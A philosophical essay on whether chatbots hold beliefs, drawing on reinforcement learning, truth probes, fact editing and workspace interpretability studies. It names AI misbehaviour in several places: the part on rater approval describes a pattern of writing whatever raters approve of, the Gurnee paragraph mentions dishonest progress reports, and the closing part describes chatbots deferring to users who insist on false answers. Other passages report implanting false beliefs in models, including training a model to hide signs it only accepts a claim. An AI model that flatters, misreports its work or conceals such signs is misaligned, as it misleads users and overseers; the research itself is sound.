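Suppose a chatbot writes four replies about the capital of France. Two name Paris and get 1, and two name Lyon and get 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so A is +1 for the Paris replies and −1 for the Lyon replies. Training then makes every token in a Paris reply more likely and every token in a Lyon reply less likely. If all four replies begin with "The", two of them raise the probability of that word and two lower it, so the effects roughly cancel.

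The method also applies a correction to each token separately, which Zheng and colleagues blame for training runs that collapsed. They propose correcting whole replies instead, because "the unit of optimization objective should match the unit of reward". Their work suggests, though they don't discuss biology, that the gene's-eye analogy fits reinforcement learning better than training on text. Whole replies succeed or fail, as organisms do, and the tokens in each reply become more or less likely together.

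The analogy needs one change, because training alters weights rather than copying tokens, and so makes some ways of processing text more common in the model. An essay from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests that we should expect AI systems to have whatever "cognitive patterns" lead to behaviour that causes those patterns to be selected. On this version, the patterns are like genes and the replies are like organisms. One pattern could be a belief-like state about Paris, and another could be a habit of writing whatever the raters approve of. Both would produce "Paris" as long as the raters know the right answer, and they would give different answers only where the raters are wrong. So reinforcement learning also gives the debunker a new alternative to belief as an explanation of the reply.

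It can also change what a model is able to do. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) reports an experiment in which a small model had to determine whether a string of 50 ones and zeros contained an odd or even number of ones. While the model trained only on next-token prediction, its accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing. When the researchers switched to reinforcement learning, its accuracy began to rise at once and its replies grew longer. The model produced one token at a time both before and after the switch, so producing one token at a time can't explain the improvement.

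Debunkers can reply that nothing fundamental has changed. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) argues that GPT-5's "reasoning", though advanced, still works by completing tokens. That is true, but it only restates the mechanism. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) makes the stronger point that reinforcement learning redistributes probability among replies the model could already produce, because developers limit how far it may move from its earlier probabilities. This doesn't count against the analogy with natural selection, which also works only on existing variants, but it does mean that the earlier training still matters.

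In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found traces of training on next-token prediction in o1-preview, one of the first models OpenAI trained to reason using reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable messages to 92 per cent for the most probable. It did much better than older models on rare versions of common tasks, and later models may be less sensitive to probability. McCoy and colleagues conclude that we need to consider every kind of training a system has had. An account of a current chatbot that mentions only next-token prediction therefore doesn't fully describe even its training.

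### Arguments that belief is ruled out

A debunker who says that belief is ruled out needs a condition that every believer must meet and evidence that the chatbot doesn't meet it. They don't need a better explanation of the chatbot's answers.

Emily Bender and three colleagues argued in 2021 that a language model's text isn't grounded in any intention to communicate or any model of the reader's mind, because its training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues think this is hard to establish, because models may learn to represent people's intentions so that they can predict what people write or produce replies people will like. They also doubt that cognitive science is advanced enough to say with confidence what understanding or consciousness requires.

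*How LLMs Might Think* (2026) discusses an argument by Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang that bears more directly on belief. They say that if a model thinks, it is rational, meaning most of its inferences are correct. But its premises would always be beliefs about which tokens tend to follow which, and such beliefs don't support conclusions about the world. The model would be like someone who infers that Paris is a capital merely because the word "Paris" often comes after the word "capital". They conclude that the model isn't rational and therefore doesn't think.

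The weak point is the claim about the premises. If a model can represent France as well as the word "France", its premises needn't be only about tokens. Philosophers disagree about whether it can when they discuss the content of its internal states. People also learn most capitals from what others say and write, so drawing conclusions about the world from text isn't always a mistake.

### From "explained lower down" to "eliminated"

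Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues defend what they call modest inflationism. Inflationists hold that at least some attributions of mental states to language models are right. Modest inflationists count people's readiness to make such attributions as evidence for them, though further findings can overturn it. They allow attributions of belief and desire, because there are plausible, undemanding accounts of these states, but they are more cautious about attributing consciousness.

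Their main example of an undemanding account is Fodor's version of representationalism. They admit that it may be false or incomplete as a theory of human belief, but say that a model that meets Fodor's conditions would then still have a simpler mental state, which they call an "F-belief". An F-belief requires more than Chalmers's quasi-belief, since behaviour alone doesn't establish it. So modest inflationism doesn't yet show that the user was right about Paris, because someone still has to find out whether the chatbot has the state.

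The appeal to ordinary practice is the weakest part of the position, because it faces the same objection as Cappelen and Dever's trust in the usual signs of a mind. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues are more convincing when they use ordinary practice as a guide to how broad the concept of belief is. Biologists decided that kelp isn't a plant, but they still considered what people called plants when deciding which natural group the word should name.

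A debunker needs to do more than say that arithmetic explains the chatbot's answers. They must find either something belief requires that people have and chatbots lack, or a rival explanation at the same level as belief that predicts the chatbot's behaviour better. The preference for common numbers was such a rival for GPT-4's counting, and it moved that attribution towards the replacement end of the continuum between reduction and replacement. Other candidates are a memorised sentence and a habit of pleasing raters. In the Paris case, a rival would have to predict the answers in French, the rejection of Lyon and the advice to the tourist, which "it predicts the next token" does not do.

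## What have interpretability experiments found?

Mechanistic interpretability offers a more direct way to choose between a belief explanation and its rivals. Researchers can look inside the network for a state that functions as a belief, then interfere with it and see whether that function is lost. No experiment has yet isolated a state that could be called the belief that Paris is the capital of France, but several have found some of the properties such a state would need.

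### Reading truth off activations

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell gave language models short statements and trained a probe to tell the true ones from the false ones using only the models' activations. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, illustrate the method with an example in which the researcher labels "China is bigger than the Vatican" true and "Russia is smaller than Hungary" false. If the probe then sorts new statements correctly, researchers usually infer that the model represents which statements are true.

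Burns and colleagues had already tried to do without labels. They paired each claim with its negation and searched for a direction in activation space along which exactly one of the two comes out true. If the probe gives the claim a probability p and the negation a probability q, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

The left-hand term is zero only if the two probabilities add up to 1, and the right-hand term penalises a probe that outputs 0.5 for every statement. A probe that assigns 1 to "Paris is the capital of France" and 0 to its negation gets a perfect score of zero. But so does a probe that tracks what most people believe, because popular belief also separates a claim from its negation.

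Levinstein and Herrmann raised this kind of worry about the method. They tested probes like Azaria and Mitchell's, trained on affirmative statements, and found that the probes failed on negated sentences.

Later work suggests why they failed. According to Friedman and Duede, Marks and Tegmark argued in 2024 that large enough models do represent truth along a line, and showed that changing activations could make a model treat a true statement as false. Bürger and colleagues then found two directions instead of one. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let n be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Their proposal is roughly that the activations contain

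τg + τns

where g is a general truth direction and s is a direction whose sign flips under negation. A probe that has seen only affirmative statements, for which n is always 1, will learn to read along g + s. On a negated statement it gets

(g + s) · (τg − τs) = τ(|g|² − |s|²)

If g and s are equally long, this is zero for true and false statements alike, so the probe does no better than chance. If s is longer, the probe is wrong every time. A probe along g alone classifies both kinds of statement correctly if g and s are at right angles.

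So the early failures don't show that models lack a general representation of truth. Friedman and Duede still find it odd that a believer would have a direction for truth and hardly use it. They also report that the evidence is still unclear on whether models rely on these directions when they write, which Herrmann and Levinstein's use standard requires for belief.

Another difficulty is that, on ordinary facts, what the model takes to be true nearly always matches what is true. The most informative results since then come from models that researchers deliberately gave false information.

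### Overwriting a fact

Meng and colleagues (2022) tried to find where a GPT model stores a fact and then change that fact. They gave the model a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and added random noise to the vectors for the name until the model no longer gave the right answer. They then restored the original activations one layer and token position at a time. Restoring the middle-layer activations at the last token of the name often brought back the right answer.

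They concluded that weights in those layers act as an associative memory, like the grid W described earlier, in which each country's vector retrieves its capital's. Changing one association then takes only a small addition to the grid. If k is the vector for the Eiffel Tower, with length 1, and v is the vector for the answer "Rome", the simplest version is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ

Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk), which is v, so the model now gives Rome as the tower's location. As before, the edit changes the output for every vector that is not at right angles to k, so Meng and colleagues used a more elaborate formula to limit the damage to other facts.

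The edit changed one stored fact and mostly left the others alone, which looked like what a reducer was hoping for. But in 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that the layers where restoring activations helped most did not predict which layers were best to edit. Edits often succeeded in layers where restoring activations had shown little sign of the fact.

The design of the network makes this less surprising. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so an edit at many different depths can push the total towards "Rome". An edit that makes a model say "Rome" shows that the edited weights can control the answer, but not that the model kept its belief there.

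### How deeply do models believe what researchers implant?

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, asked whether an implanted falsehood behaves like something the model learned in the ordinary way. They mostly used Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B and 24 false claims of varying plausibility. The most plausible concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others concerned earlier events or technical matters, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. The least plausible contradicted basic science, including a claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, so that doubling the distance between two bodies would divide the pull by eight instead of four.

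The researchers compared three ways of implanting a claim in a model. The first was a system prompt, the best of 20 that Claude wrote to be as convincing as possible. The second was AlphaEdit, a more recent method of editing weights directly. The third was training the model on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, written as if the claim were true. They mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages, because a model trained on the synthetic documents alone tends to bring up the claim unprompted.

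Part of believing a claim is using it where it is relevant, so researchers tested whether models did this. They taught models that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, then asked them to write code for a smart oven, describe the safety rules of a commercial kitchen, and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. Another model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the true one. The prompted models and those trained on documents usually applied the false temperature in such tasks. Models edited with AlphaEdit often adopted one consequence of a claim but not the others.

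To put the models under pressure, Slocum and colleagues told them that their training had included something false and asked them to reason from first principles. They also had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often stopped endorsing the claim, while models trained on documents mostly kept endorsing it, except for some of the least plausible claims. Longer reasoning made little difference. In one case Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, wrote that 350°F is the usual advice but still settled on 450°F.

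A believer should give way to good evidence, and here the arguments against the false claim were correct, so resisting them isn't in itself a mark of belief. The result is impressive only if the model defends the false temperature about as firmly as things it learned normally. Models also treated some implanted claims inconsistently. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

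Slocum and colleagues then trained a truth probe on general knowledge and applied it to the implanted claims. Whether the claims were implanted by prompting or through documents, the probe tended to classify the implanted claim as true and the correct one as false, except for the least plausible facts. This is a better result than early probes could offer, because its classifications matched what the model had been led to accept rather than what was true.

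Slocum and colleagues ran a stricter test, searching for any direction that separates implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, including the true ones so that a probe couldn't succeed merely by recognising the style of synthetic documents. They then trained probes on all but one of the subjects and tested them on the remaining one. The probes caught most of the falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. However, a probe's ability to distinguish the falsehoods doesn't show that the model disbelieves them. One of the probes turned out to rely partly on whether a text seemed normal or surprising, and synthetic documents use more words that express surprise.

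The experiment also bears on whether a model can gain one belief while keeping the rest, as propositional modularity requires. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, asked models whether things were real, using a mix of real things, famous fictions such as Hogwarts, and made-up things such as the Ondari River. Models trained on thousands of documents about one false fact became worse at telling real from fictional, so the training changed more than one belief. The training method may simply be too crude, since thousands of articles treating a falsehood as real could also make a model less suspicious in general.

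### States a model can report and reason with

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) started with the concepts that a model is ready to put into words and investigated what else the model uses them for. This differs from probing for truth, which requires a sentence to classify. Anthropic published the study in July 2026, and most of the experiments used its model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

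The name comes from a theory that the brain has many specialised processes that work separately, and a small shared "workspace" that makes selected information available to all of them. Gurnee and colleagues make claims about which information Claude can report and reason with, but take no position on whether it has experiences.

They introduced a tool called the Jacobian lens. If someone nudges a number in a middle layer, the nudge passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final vectors, from which the model computes its next tokens. A Jacobian is a grid that records how far each final number shifts per unit of nudge to each middle number. Its values depend on the prompt, so Gurnee and colleagues averaged over a thousand prompts:

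J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(middle)

Here h(middle) is the vector at one token in a middle layer, and h(final) is the last layer's vector at the same token or a later one. Multiplying an activation by J and converting the result into token scores, as the model does in its last step, gives a list of words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to output, immediately or later.

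When Claude is given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Each word has its own direction, so the experimenters could measure how far the activation pointed towards "spider" and towards "ant", then swap the two amounts without changing anything else. This changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6.

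Across 50 prompts that needed an unspoken step like this, swapping the concept produced the answer that fit the new one 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, and 70 per cent of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the unspoken concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answer. This suggests that the model used the concept to work out the answer, and that the swaps didn't work just because the direction for "ant" already contains a bit of "6".

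In one experiment, the prompt was "the capital of France is". Swapping the concept of France for China produced the Chinese capital, and the same swap changed the answers about the country's language and continent. A belief about Paris must also be usable for different purposes. But the method was far from reliable. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, it gave the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and worst for numbers, and mostly failed where the lens had barely detected the original concept.

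These directions never account for more than a tenth of the variation in the network's activations. To check whether they mattered more than the rest, Gurnee and colleagues built a separate representation of each unspoken concept and split it in two. Swapping the part that the lens could read changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the other, much larger part changed it in 28 per cent, but this fell to 6 per cent when the experimenters stopped that part from affecting the readable one.

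Some behaviour bypassed the workspace. While Claude read a Spanish passage, the experimenters replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its workspace. Claude then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The same pattern held across eight passages. Claude's answers suggest it believed the passage was in French, while its continuation suggests it believed the passage was in Spanish.

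The chatbot's answer about France may also be partly automatic. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the strongest workspace directions, multi-step reasoning collapsed, but recall of simple facts largely survived. So Claude may not need the workspace to answer "Paris", even though a swap there can change the answer. Asking which river runs through the capital of France would be a better test, because the model would have to use "Paris" without saying it.

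The experimenters also changed how Haiku 4.5 behaved by training only what it would say about its behaviour. They trained it to give honest reflections when someone interrupted a task and asked for them. In later tasks without interruptions, its score for dishonest progress reports fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they removed the ethical concepts that the training had added to the workspace, the score rose back to 0.22. This is fairly strong evidence that some of the states that shape what a model says also guide what it does.

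None of these states is yet a belief, because the lens lists words without showing how the model has combined them. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight". Such a list therefore falls short of Chalmers's thought log. The lens also misses concepts that have no single-token name, and sometimes returns words that nobody can interpret.

The Jacobian lens may also favour some states over others. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) argues that these are "coherent" directions, roughly those along which a small change grows and has consistent effects as it moves through the network. A concept that the lens doesn't show may therefore still be there. However, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, has replicated some of Anthropic's main findings on an open model. His replication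 appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues.

### From concepts to facts, and several mechanisms at once

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, offer a way to fit such findings together. They start from Wittgenstein's remark that one kind of understanding consists in "seeing connections", and distinguish three kinds of connection that a model might learn.

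Beckmann and Queloz describe conceptual understanding as connecting different appearances of the same thing. Their main example is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input is the bridge's name, a description in another language or a photograph. They stress that this response isn't enough to show that the feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge, since it might stand for bridges or landmarks in general. But the feature activated most strongly only for this bridge, and turning it up changed what Claude said. When a user asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's, the altered model named the Golden Gate Bridge.

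State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, for example that Michael Jordan is a basketball player. A belief about Paris would belong at this level. Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule, as in the network that switched from memorising sums to using a general method of adding. Beckmann and Queloz note that such networks often become simpler inside just as they start to get new cases right, which is hard to explain if they are only storing more examples.

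This scheme helps us judge how much a finding shows about belief. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is good evidence that Claude has a concept of the bridge, but it doesn't show that Claude believes the bridge is in San Francisco. There is also some doubt about the features themselves, because researchers found many of them with sparse autoencoders, which can split one concept into several features or pick up accidents of the data.

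Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the models' understanding is still radically different from ours. They base this on "parallel mechanisms", the different methods a model may use at once for the same task. For example, earlier work at Anthropic found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had done this, Claude described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) mention this research in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* as evidence that a model's account of its own adding has little to do with how it got the answer.

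Parallel mechanisms make a belief harder to locate. A chatbot might reach "Paris" both by retrieving a fact about France and by completing a familiar phrase. If a researcher disabled one route, the other could still produce the answer, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the disabled route had played no role. When both routes run together, there may be no simple answer to which one produced "Paris", though common sense expects a simple answer when we ask why Inspector Clouseau suspects the butler. A reducer can allow a belief to have several causes, but must then explain what makes them causes of one belief.

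### Are internal findings too fragile?

Friedman and Duede think research of this kind often has the wrong starting point. In their view, researchers start with a list of things that beliefs do, find an internal state that seems to do them, and call it a belief. Friedman and Duede object that this method can't rule out other explanations, and their best example is acceptance.

To accept something, in the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense, is to treat it as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. During a trial, a defence lawyer may accept that her client is innocent and build her argument on it. An acceptance guides behaviour and has to fit with other things the person accepts, so a state that met the standards for belief might only be an acceptance. Philosophers tell the two apart by what happens when the situation changes. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay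 much the same across settings, while acceptances change with what is at stake. A probe applied to activations from a single setting can't detect that difference.

Probe results can also depend on how researchers label the data. In the work on Othello, probes gave very different results depending on whether researchers labeled pieces as black or white or by whether they belonged to the player whose turn it was.

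Friedman and Duede propose that researchers begin by observing how a model's behaviour varies as they change its instructions, the kind of request, the tools it can use and how much of the conversation it can see. They borrow the argument from neuroscience. Biologists studying how certain fish respond to one another's electrical signals discovered a mechanism for filtering narrow signals only after they had watched the fish hunt and realised that such signals come from prey. Friedman and Duede don't object to looking inside models, but they think we can answer many practical questions about models without deciding whether models have beliefs.

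Slocum's results support them in one respect. On the standard truth probe, claims that came only from a prompt looked much like claims the model believed. Only the hostile questions showed that the model had accepted the prompted claims without believing them, so anyone relying on the probe alone would have mistaken acceptance for belief.

The best answer to Friedman and Duede is that behaviour can mislead us in the same way, so each kind of evidence has to check the other. Sutradhar and Roger tried to train one small model, Qwen3-8B, to believe any claim placed in a labelled slot in its prompt. Before training, the model often went along with the claim but said it came from the prompt, much as the lawyer might say she was speaking for her client. They counted an answer as a success only if the model acted on the claim and never named the prompt as its source. On simple questions about claims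 it hadn't trained on, the success rate was 9 per cent before training, 65 per cent after training with 100 facts and 86 per cent with 10,000.

Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model directly for not mentioning the prompt. The success rate rose again, but they warn that this training makes the success rate harder to trust. Mentioning the prompt is a sign that a model merely accepts a claim without believing it. A model that has learned to hide that sign will appear to believe the claim to anyone who looks for the sign, even across varied settings.

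Researchers used the Jacobian lens to count how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the middle layers while the model was answering. In the original model, the count rose sharply for false claims. In the trained models, a false claim in the slot produced about as few of these words as a true one. This is some evidence that the trained models weren't rejecting the claim internally, but it isn't conclusive, because the lens came from the original model and training might have moved the rejection into a form that the lens can't read. The trained models also gave way to pushback more easily than models trained on documents about a single claim, so a behavioural test again revealed something that the internal test had missed.

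On this answer, internal findings still need behavioural evidence, but behaviour should not be the final test. The workspace study already combines the two, since the experimenters made the same internal change while Claude performed different tasks with the same passage. But most of its tasks were short and artificial, and nobody has followed a single belief through the range of conversations that Friedman and Duede have in mind.

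### How the findings measure up

The table scores each line of research against the three conditions of propositional modularity and the four standards for belief representations. "Untested" means the experiments described here don't address that condition or standard.

| | Truth probes | Edited facts | Implanted facts | Workspace concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Functionally discrete** | Untested | Partly: one answer can change while most stay | Doubtful: training also blurred real and fictional | Yes for concepts, untested for beliefs |
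| **Semantically interpretable** | Partly: "true" has rival labels | Untested | Partly: a probe reads most as true | Yes for single words, untested for propositions |
| **Causal role** | Some evidence | The weights have one, but may not be where the fact was stored | Shown in behaviour, not traced to a state | Yes, though many swaps fail |
| **Accuracy** | Good on simple facts | Not applicable: the facts are false on purpose | Not applicable: the facts are false on purpose | Untested |
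| **Coherence** | Early probes failed, later ones do better | Poor: consequences often don't follow | Good for plausible claims, weak for absurd ones | Untested for sentences |
| **Uniformity** | Good across topics, mixed for negation | Untested | Holds only for the most plausible claims | Untested for truth |
| **Use** | Unclear | Poor beyond direct answers | Good in behaviour | Good for reasoning and reports, not for automatic tasks |

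Truth probes apply to whole sentences, but it is unclear whether the model uses what they find. The workspace experiments show that a model uses certain states, but those states correspond to single words. A representationalist needs a state that corresponds to a whole sentence and that the model uses, and none of the experiments has identified one.

To test the user's remark, researchers would have to find what binds "Paris", "France" and "capital" together as something the model affirms. They would then reverse only that and check whether the chatbot also gives the tourist different directions to the French parliament while still naming Madrid as the capital of Spain.

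The Clouseau question, whether the belief about the hotel or the one about the railway led to a particular verdict, looks easier to study because researchers can already suppress single concepts with the Jacobian lens. If a model's verdict always depended a little on both beliefs, the argument by Ramsey, Stich and Garon would still hold for a far larger network than the one they built.

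## Do the differences from human believers matter?

Suppose researchers did isolate a state that represents Paris as the capital of France and shapes whatever the chatbot writes about France. A critic could accept the finding and still refuse to call the state a belief, on the grounds that the chatbot has never seen Paris and wouldn't mind being wrong about it. Local eliminativists need a difference like this between the chatbot and the geography teacher. But some differences may not show that the chatbot lacks the belief. A difference might rule out reducing the belief to a state inside the model without making the attribution false, or it might show only that the chatbot's beliefs are unlike the teacher's.

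### Contact with the world

The teacher has probably never been to Burundi, and most of what she believes about capitals came from books and other people. But she can go and find out, which the imaginary system BOT cannot do. Shanahan holds that anything with beliefs must have this ability.

He hesitated to attribute beliefs even to a system that regularly consults Wikipedia and edits its model's weights to match, because when Alice looks something up, she does more than update a model of word sequences. She is an animal who shares a world and a language with others. That is true, but sharing a world and a language is a different requirement from being able to revise beliefs in the light of evidence, which the imagined system can do.

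When today's chatbots search the web, the software usually adds the page to the conversation without changing the model's weights. If a reliable page reported that France had moved its capital, the chatbot could answer accordingly until the conversation ended, but it would start from "Paris" again in the next one. Similarly, a person with severe amnesia can't form lasting new memories, but she still believes what she learned before her injury.

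Many chatbots also have a memory feature, which saves notes and inserts them into later conversations. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything down in a notebook he always carries and trusts. They argued that Otto believes the museum is on 53rd Street even before he looks it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for other people. If they are right, a chatbot's saved notes could be part of what it believes, and a reducer would have to look at the notes as well as the network.

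Running code is a better test than consulting web pages and notes, which a critic can object are only more text, because a program passes or fails regardless of what anyone has written about it. A software agent that expects its repair to work, sees the test fail and looks for another cause is doing much of what Shanahan asked for, though it deals with only a small part of the world.

Images are a harder case. Shanahan thought talk of belief would be less problematic for a system that formed hypotheses about a picture, checked them, perhaps by asking a person, and learned not to repeat the false ones, but most systems of the time didn't check hypotheses this way. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) cites recent studies in which models that accept images or sound rely too much on text and describe things that aren't there, and concludes that their outputs mostly reflect internal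 statistics. The studies show that these models' contact with the world is unreliable, but people with poor eyesight also see what they expect to see. Researchers can test whether a model is using a picture by changing only the picture and seeing whether the description changes.

Shanahan's requirement therefore supports not attributing beliefs to the bare model, which cannot check anything. It gives a much weaker reason not to attribute them to a system with tools. A chatbot that answers from its weights alone is in between, since a user can correct it, but only while the conversation lasts.

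### Saying something and meaning it

Leighton begins *Do LLMs Speak?* by asking whether a model that produces the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" has said anything. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that it hasn't, because words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and language models lack these intentions.

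In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying kind of bat and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see it is a cricket bat, so her listeners naturally think she means the cricket bat. Yet most people would judge her statement false, so her intention seems to determine what she said even though nobody else could guess it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to every word, because any string of letters could mean anything in some possible language. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about a car only if the speaker is using British English.

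Such intentions needn't be conscious. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment. On their account, she intends to talk about the animal if a thought containing the animal concept explains her words. This standard is undemanding, and researchers can use it to test the claim about language models.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think models fail the test because the software gives "bat" the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. That is true when the text enters the network, but attention then changes the vector according to context, so "bat" has one vector in a sentence about caves and another in a sentence about cricket. The network can therefore have two states where Sita has two concepts. Such states can also explain what a model writes. When experimenters replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside Claude, it named a different author.

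Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine English\*, a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings. They argue that a model trained on English\* would learn the same weights as one trained on English, as long as the text had the same statistics. They use the example against Lederman and Mahowald's suggestion that a model's output gets its meaning from human writing, somewhat as a photocopy does. The example shows that the weights alone don't determine what the words mean, but people's brains may not determine this either. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a distant planet where a different liquid fills the lakes and people call it "water". Someone there could be in the same internal state as someone on Earth and still mean something different by the word.

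If meaning depends partly on history, a model's words might get their meaning from the people who wrote its training text. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue for this with the case of Lucy, who can use the name "Peano" to talk about the mathematician even though she knows it only from a false sentence on a website. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with Saul Kripke's example of a person who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. That person isn't talking about the emperor, so borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. The dispute then depends once more on whether models can have such undemanding intentions.

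Even if a model's outputs were meaningless, it could have beliefs. A dog can believe that its owner is at the door without being able to say so. If the outputs were meaningless, that would mainly affect people who infer a chatbot's beliefs directly from its sentences. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that those sentences have only an "ersatz" meaning, which readers supply by pretending that a competent speaker wrote them. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, similarly holds that chatbots' outputs are literally meaningless but meaningful within a fiction. A representationalist could accept both views and still look for the belief inside the network. To support elimination, Hattiangadi and Schoubye would need their stronger claim that models have no attitudes of the relevant kind, and that claim relies on the mistake about "bat".

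### Borrowed meaning

A thermometer's reading of 22°C seems to be about the temperature of the room. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but hasn't made a mistake, unlike a person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard. Keshet calls the person's belief intrinsically intentional, because it means something to the person who has it. The thermometer's intentionality is derived, because it depends on the people who read the display. Haugeland discussed the same contrast in *Semantic Engines*, using the example of writing, which has meaning only because people give it meaning.

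Keshet argues that language models have only derived intentionality and therefore aren't morally responsible for anything. Responsibility requires commitments that an agent recognises as its own. We blame someone who deliberately deceives a friend, but not someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. Keshet points out that a model only samples from a probability distribution, and that sampling at random isn't choosing.

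That is right about randomness, but it tells us little about belief. A two-year-old can believe that her ball is under the sofa although nobody holds her morally responsible, and adults don't choose most of their beliefs either. When the chatbot answers the question about France, sampling mostly changes the wording of the same answer. If it produced "Paris" half the time and "Lyon" the other half, we would have reason to doubt the belief because of the inconsistency, not the sampling.

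A model's internal states don't obviously have derived intentionality in Keshet's sense. Nobody decided what a network's activations stand for, as people did with the thermometer's display, so researchers have to run experiments to find out. One could say that the activations derive their meaning from training instead. Dennett had an answer to this in *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987), where he imagined someone who wants to live until the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to carry and protect their hibernating body. The robot's goals derive from its builder's, even if it has to make plans that the builder never foresaw. But natural selection built people in much the same way, to carry and protect their genes. Dennett concluded that human intentionality is also derived, and that this doesn't make it any less real.

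Critics of Dennett reply that natural selection intends nothing, so people can't have borrowed their meaning from it. This reply distinguishes people from language models only if it doesn't also apply to the models. Developers do intend a model to predict text and answer questions, but none of them intended any particular pattern of activation to be about France.

Keshet could still require that a state mean something to the system itself. If that means the system must have experiences, the argument depends on whether belief requires consciousness. If it means the system must use the state to guide what it does, researchers can test for it, and the experiments on concepts inside Claude give some evidence that Claude meets the requirement. Keshet allows that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis, so the argument doesn't rule out reduction. It supports local elimination only for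 someone who thinks belief requires experience and is confident that models have none.

### Computers that don't give a damn

In *Understanding Natural Language* (1979), Haugeland complained that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that "computers don't give a damn". One of his examples of what a reader needs to know was a sentence about someone who left a raincoat in the bathtub because it was still wet. To see that "it" refers to the raincoat, a reader has to know that people hang or drop wet things where they won't spoil the floor. Such sentences were very hard for programs of the 1970s, but language models now handle them routinely.

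Haugeland thought that understanding some texts takes more than common sense. He argued that a reader has to care about what kind of person they are to understand a story about guilt or self-respect. A model's skill at discussing such stories doesn't refute him, because he was making a claim about what understanding is. People do understand fears they have never felt, such as a soldier's under fire, but only by drawing on fears they have felt. If a model has never cared about anything, it has nothing similar to draw on.

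None of this seems to apply to knowing plain facts, such as the capital of France, which doesn't require self-respect. Haugeland's later essays, including *Truth and Rule-Following* (1998) and *Authentic Intentionality* (2002), contain an argument that does. He had earlier said that interpreters must commit themselves to the standards of the stance they adopt. He now argued that thinkers must commit themselves too if their thoughts are to be about objects at all.

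A scientist whose measurements contradict each other checks them again. If the conflict remains, she questions her instruments and methods, and if nothing else works, she may have to give up the theory that made the results look impossible. She can't ignore the conflict, and nobody else can refuse to tolerate it on her behalf. Haugeland believed that without this refusal, her thoughts would be answerable only to habit or to her colleagues' opinions, and not to the things they are about.

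Chatbots don't look promising by this standard. A user who insists that the capital of France is Lyon can sometimes get a chatbot to apologise and agree, but it then tells the next user "Paris". Keshet makes a similar point about ethics: a model may write that people ought to keep their promises and later justify breaking one, and Keshet thinks it has no means of reconciling the two or treating either as binding. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) describes the difference in terms of autonomy. When two people talk, each brings their own norms and has to maintain them against the influence of the other's. On this account, a language model has no such autonomy, and people are getting back language that they put into it.

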